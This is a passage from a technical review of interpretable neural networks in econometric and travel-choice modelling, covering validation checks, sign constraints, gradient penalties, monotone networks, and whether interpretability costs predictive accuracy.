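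The final logit has a slope of 1.06 and a constant of −2.18. The predicted probability of having a job is therefore 49% after two months of high scores and 73% after three. These figures apply to the study's sample, in which half of the observations were unemployed, so one would have to adjust the constant before estimating a city's unemployment rate.

The network classified 94.5% of the test cases correctly, compared with 92.8% for the best logit and 92.9% for the best random forest or ordinary network. But Yang and colleagues gave the other models a few hand-constructed features instead of the payment records. The comparison therefore shows that the filter summarises the records well, but not that a readable network is more accurate than an ordinary one with the same information.

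The weights in the second step, which Yang and colleagues interpret as the relative importance of each scheme, are harder to interpret than the filter. The housing fund has a weight of 4.19 and maternity insurance only 0.62. Yet no unemployed person in the sample paid for maternity insurance, while 443 paid into the housing fund, so a maternity payment alone is stronger evidence that someone has a job. Unemployment insurance has a weight of −4, from which Yang and colleagues infer that people who start paying it are more likely to lose their jobs. But about 98% of both groups paid it, so its effect can hardly be separated from that of the constant, which is 3.67. When they deleted a tenth of the payments, the weight on unemployment insurance shrank to −2.12.

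## Checking the readings and weighing flexibility against them

Many of the misleading estimates in the earlier sections came from networks that predicted well, so accurate predictions don't guarantee that an estimate is sound. Five checks catch many of these errors. The first is to refit the network, because an estimate that changes with every training run isn't worth checking further.

### Five checks

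1. Refit the network from about 20 random starting points and report the spread of the quantity of interest, not only of the accuracy. Feng and colleagues trained a network ten times on a small sample of Chicago trips. The log-likelihoods had a standard deviation of less than 1%. But the share of travellers for whom a higher cost reduced demand averaged 66%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The check fails if the sign changes between runs or if the spread is large enough to change a decision. A smaller network or an average over a group may help. If not, the data do not determine the quantity.
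2. Check signs and sizes for individuals. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, give a recipe that needs only a model's predictions. Raise an option's cost by 1% of its observed range, count how often its predicted probability falls, and calculate each person's value of time the same way. If many people have the wrong sign, find out who they are before forcing the sign to be right, because a variable may be missing.
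3. Simulate from a known model. Keep the real inputs, draw new outcomes from a simple model with known coefficients, and run the whole procedure on them, including the choice of network size. If the estimates miss the truth by more than their reported uncertainty, the method is unsuitable for these data. One of the simulations should be awkward, with a curved price effect or strongly correlated inputs.
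4. Look beyond the observed range. Train on the cheaper trips and test on the most expensive ones. The loan data showed that models can agree within the range and differ completely outside it. In *A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions* (2026), four versions of a flexible model had similar utility curves where trips were common but different ones at the extremes. The linear logit was no safer, since it extended its straight line and gave long or expensive trips a very large disutility. If the models disagree, report effects only for the observed range.
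5. Compare with a simple model on the same test data. If the network predicts no better, report the simple model. If it predicts better and gives a different answer, look for the curve or interaction responsible and add it to the simple model. All of a person's answers must stay in the same part of the sample. When Wang, Sun and colleagues split the Swissmetro answers at random, every test answer came from someone who was also in the training data.

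### Positive travel-time elasticities in Singapore

The second check revealed a problem in *DeepLogit* (Oon, Mepparambath and Feng, 2025), a study of how public transport passengers choose their routes. The researchers used smart-card records from a weekday in February 2018, when passengers made about 4.5 million journeys. They started with a logit in the logarithms of four route variables: time in the vehicle, fare, walking time and number of transfers. They then added card type, land use around the stations, and the squares and products of all these inputs. A further version used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 3.4 million weights.

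| Model | Time coefficient | Fare coefficient | Validation accuracy | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −2.45 | −1 (fixed) | 75.2% | 0.781 |
| Quadratic, unconstrained | −0.84 | +0.28 | 78.7% | 0.675 |
| Quadratic, route variables separated | −0.71 | −1 (fixed) | 77.9% | 0.718 |
| Quadratic, constrained | −2.45 (fixed) | −1 (fixed) | 77.8% | 0.707 |
| Transformer, unconstrained | −2.26 | −0.09 | 83.6% | 0.496 |
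| Transformer, constrained | −2.45 (fixed) | −1 (fixed) | 82.9% | 0.524 |

The loss is the average negative log-likelihood, so lower is better. In the unconstrained and separated quadratic models, a longer ride made a route more attractive if the trip took less than 40 minutes.

To build the constrained models, Oon and colleagues first estimate the logit, then freeze its four coefficients and train only the rest of each model. In the constrained transformer, the route variables bypass the network, so the elasticity with respect to travel time is −2.45(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the route. This elasticity is about −1.2 when P is 50%, and it can never be positive.

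Oon and colleagues put the "cost of parameter interpretability" at about one percentage point of accuracy. Measured by the loss, the constraint removes about 30% of the quadratic model's improvement over the logit, but only 10% of the transformer's.

Freezing a coefficient does not always fix the effect. The constrained quadratic model has a walking-time coefficient of −2.89, yet its walking-time elasticity is positive for walks under 15 minutes. The model probably keeps the ten squares and products of the four route variables, because it has 4,478 parameters, exactly the number it would have with those terms. If so, walking time also acts through its square and three products, which a table of the frozen coefficients would not show.

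Oon and colleagues suggest that some passengers prolong short trips to run errands within Singapore's 45-minute free transfer window, and that others walk further to take a train instead of a bus. Both explanations are plausible, but the second reflects a preference for trains, which the model omits, rather than a liking for walking. Freezing the coefficient hides the wrong sign without adding the missing variable. The original logit also omits that variable, so its frozen coefficient may be biased too.

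### Fit and usable values of time in London

Zhou and colleagues treat each travel mode as a point in a graph. A line between two modes lets the attributes of one affect the utility of the other. The nested version draws lines within groups of similar modes, as in a nested logit. The complete version connects all the modes, the top-K version learns which lines to keep, and the attention version weights the lines differently for each traveller.

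They compared these networks with five other models on 81,086 London trips, with a fifth of the households held back for testing. ResLogit adds a network's correction to a logit's utility, while ASU-DNN has a separate network for each mode. A value of time counts as valid here if both the time and the cost derivative are negative:

| Model | Log-likelihood per trip | Accuracy | Valid, car | Valid, public transport |
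|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −0.751 | 71.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Nested logit | −0.750 | 71.3% | 100% | 100% |
| TasteNet-MNL | −0.728 | 72.0% | 100% | 100% |
| ResLogit | −0.711 | 72.4% | 93% | 100% |
| ASU-DNN | −0.699 | 73.1% | 14% | 79% |
| Nested graph network | −0.698 | 73.1% | 15% | 87% |
| Complete graph network | −0.697 | 73.0% | 24% | 83% |
| Top-K graph network | −0.697 | 73.2% | 16% | 83% |
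| Attention graph network | −0.696 | 73.1% | 34% | 82% |

Between the first row and the last, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the chosen mode rises from 47% to 50%. ResLogit achieves about three quarters of the improvement in log-likelihood and still gives a valid value of time for 93% of car trips. To get the remaining quarter, an analyst would have to accept invalid values for most car trips. However, the attention network has both the best fit and the highest share of valid values among the last five models, so better fit does not always mean fewer valid values.

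The models probably have little information about how people respond to higher car costs, because half of the trips in these data would cost 57 pence or less by car. An estimate with a valid sign can still be unreasonable in size. The attention network's median value of time for car trips is £121 an hour, compared with £40 in the logit.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the top-K network learns the same graph each time by training their best top-K specification with 20 random seeds. The resulting graphs had an average overlap of 0.66, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.61 for random graphs with the same number of lines. The difference is statistically significant but far too small to justify interpreting any single line.

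### Penalising slopes with the wrong sign

If a wrong sign has no real explanation, the analyst can discourage it during training. Feng and colleagues add a gradient penalty to the usual loss:

loss + λ Σ max(0, ∂Pᵢ/∂xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is option i's own cost or travel time, and the sum runs over travellers, options and these variables. Negative slopes add no penalty, and positive slopes add a larger penalty the steeper they are. λ sets the penalty's strength.

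They tested the penalty on trips in Chicago and London, training each network ten times. In a third test, they trained the networks on cheaper trips and evaluated them on the most expensive fifth. "Regular" is the share of travellers for whom a higher cost lowers the probability of choosing the option. The log-likelihoods are for 2,000 test trips, or 500 in the small samples:

| Data | Network | With penalty | Logit | Regular, network | Regular, with penalty |
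|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 10,000 trips | −1,352 | −1,344 | −1,426 | 88.8% | 99.0% |
| London, 10,000 trips | −1,292 | −1,289 | −1,367 | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| Chicago, 1,000 trips | −375 | −368 | −380 | 66.4% | 98.5% |
| London, 1,000 trips | −323 | −329 | −331 | 90.4% | 99.9% |
| Chicago, expensive trips | −1,356 | −1,244 | −2,026 | 31.7% | 85.7% |
| London, expensive trips | −1,138 | −1,110 | −1,302 | 18.5% | 96.8% |

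The penalty improved the fit in five of the six tests. Demand usually falls with cost, so the penalty supplies correct information that a small or narrow sample lacks. The exception was the small London sample, where penalising the slopes of the utilities instead of the probabilities improved the fit to −318.

Too strong a penalty worsens the fit and adds little regularity. In the small Chicago sample, raising λ from 0.1 to 100 in the utility version made only another 2.0% of travellers regular and worsened the log-likelihood by 4.8%. The choice of slopes to penalise also matters. Penalising the squares of all slopes, whatever their sign, flattens the demand curves. In the large Chicago sample, the versions of this penalty reduced the regular share from 89% to between 71% and 86%.

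### Networks that cannot slope the wrong way

A monotone network guarantees the sign of an input's effect. If every weight on the paths from an input to the output is positive and the activation functions never decrease, raising the input cannot lower the output. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), a medical study, describes making the weights positive by squaring them or taking their absolute values. To keep utility from rising with cost, the analyst enters cost with a minus sign. Each option's cost must also affect only that option's utility, or the guarantee won't carry over to the choice probabilities.

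Other networks build in the restriction by integrating a function that is always positive or, in the case of lattice networks, by putting inequality constraints on a table of values (*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, 2026). Kim and Bansal (2024), in *A new flexible and partially monotonic discrete choice model*, use a lattice network for the utility. The network stores utilities at points on a grid and interpolates between them. If no stored utility is higher than its neighbour at a lower cost, utility can never rise with cost.

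Feng and colleagues measured how much a hard constraint reduces fit in TasteNet-MNL, where a network produces the coefficients. Forcing the coefficients to be negative with the exponential transform lowered the log-likelihood from −1,438 to −1,440 in the large Chicago sample and from −1,306 to −1,313 in the London one. The max transform did worse. In Chicago, it lowered the log-likelihood to −1,463, and demand strictly declined with cost for only 43% of travellers because the transform can set a coefficient to exactly zero.

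*ParamBoost* (2026), which fits curves by boosting instead of using a network, also found a modest loss of predictive performance on London data. Monotonicity constraints reduced performance most when curvature was unconstrained.

Neither penalties nor monotone networks prevent extreme values of time, because demand can slope the right way and still be almost flat in cost.

### A comparison without a network

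Random forests offer another way to estimate coefficients that vary. Masini and Medeiros (2025), in *Balancing Flexibility and Interpretability*, use one for the model

E(y|x, z) = x′β(z)

Each tree divides the observations into groups by their characteristics z, using the splits that most reduce the squared errors of separate linear regressions. Half of the tree's subsample determines the splits, and an ordinary regression of y on x is then run on the other half within each final group. The estimate of β(z) is the average, over all trees, of the coefficients from the groups that contain z.

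As in TasteNet-MNL, the coefficients are marginal effects only if x and z share no variables. Masini and Medeiros prefer a forest because networks need more tuning and data, and depend more on their starting values. They also derive a test of whether the effects are the same for everyone, and the large-sample distribution of β(z) at a single z, which the method of Farrell and colleagues does not provide.

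A forest is a useful comparison for the fifth check. Suppose the estimated effect of class size from a network is twice as large in poor districts. If a forest gives the same result, it is unlikely to come from the network's design or training. But both methods assume that x acts linearly for a given z, and both will be wrong in a similar way if a relevant variable is missing.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

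Many researchers assume that making a network interpretable reduces its predictive accuracy. Oon and colleagues measured a loss of about one percentage point, and Zhou and colleagues describe a trade-off between prediction and interpretability. The Singapore result is good evidence because it compares the same network with and without frozen coefficients.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed this assumption in a 2019 article against using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. She argued that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data are structured, with meaningful variables. Many different models usually fit such data almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be interpretable.

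The London data support Rudin if accuracy is the only measure. With 10,000 trips, the logit predicted 73.0% of choices correctly and Feng and colleagues' unpenalised network 72.9%. But the network's log-likelihood, which also reflects the quality of the predicted probabilities, was 5.5% better. In Singapore, with far more data and with land use among the inputs, the transformer was also clearly more accurate than the logit. However, the results with gradient penalties support Rudin's second argument, because in the large samples the penalties produced networks with regular demand curves that fitted no worse than the irregular ones.

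Farrell and colleagues hold a third view, that structure and flexibility complement each other. The best evidence for it comes from small samples and expensive trips, where the penalty usually improved both fit and regularity. But the structure has to be right. On the expensive Chicago trips, the logit had almost perfectly regular demand curves but fitted much worse than the unpenalised network. TasteNet-MNL's demand curves were already regular on these trips, yet adding the penalty lowered its log-likelihood from −1,486 to −1,874.

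"Interpretable" means partly different things in the three views. Requiring demand curves to slope the right way does little harm to the fit and often improves it. Using a single coefficient for everybody worsens the fit more, and the loss grows with the sample. The logit's log-likelihood per trip was at most 0.025 lower than the penalised network's with 1,000 trips, and about 0.04 lower with 10,000. Keeping fixed coefficients beside a network worsens the fit less than using the logit alone, but raises the question of whether those coefficients are right.

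### Why better predictions do not validate a coefficient

Wang, Sun and colleagues provide the clearest demonstration. They start with a foundation model, a network trained in advance on many other tables of data, and add its predictions q to a logit:

V = β′x + g(q)

They estimate β first, without g, then freeze it and train a small network for g. For people not in the training data, accuracy rose by 5.7 to 6.8 percentage points on the Swissmetro data and by 1.5 points on the London data. The values of time did not change, because β was frozen. If the original cost coefficient had been badly biased, the improved model would have kept the bias.

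Training β and g together would not correct it either. Wang, Sun and colleagues prove that, with joint training, the data no longer identify the cost coefficient if an option's cost can be recovered from q. The values of time they describe as guaranteed are guaranteed only to equal the logit's, and only if q is held fixed when the cost changes, even though q was computed partly from cost.

Accuracy can reveal little about a model's coefficients. The two quadratic models from Singapore with separate route variables have accuracies of 77.9% and 77.8%, but their time coefficients are −0.71 and −2.45. For a 30-minute ride costing S$1.50, these coefficients alone imply values of time of S$2.13 and S$7.36 an hour. The separated model should fit its training data at least as well as the constrained one, since its coefficients could have taken the same values, yet its training loss is higher. Its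 training therefore probably stopped too early, so its time coefficient may not be the best-fitting one.

Even a model with the best possible predictions may give the wrong answer about a policy. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* points out that a predictive model can use any regularity in the observed data, including one produced by an unmeasured common cause. A test set drawn from the same population contains the same regularity, so using it improves the model's test score. To estimate the effect of a fare cut, an analyst needs fares that vary for reasons unrelated to such causes, as the interest rates did in the South African loan experiment.
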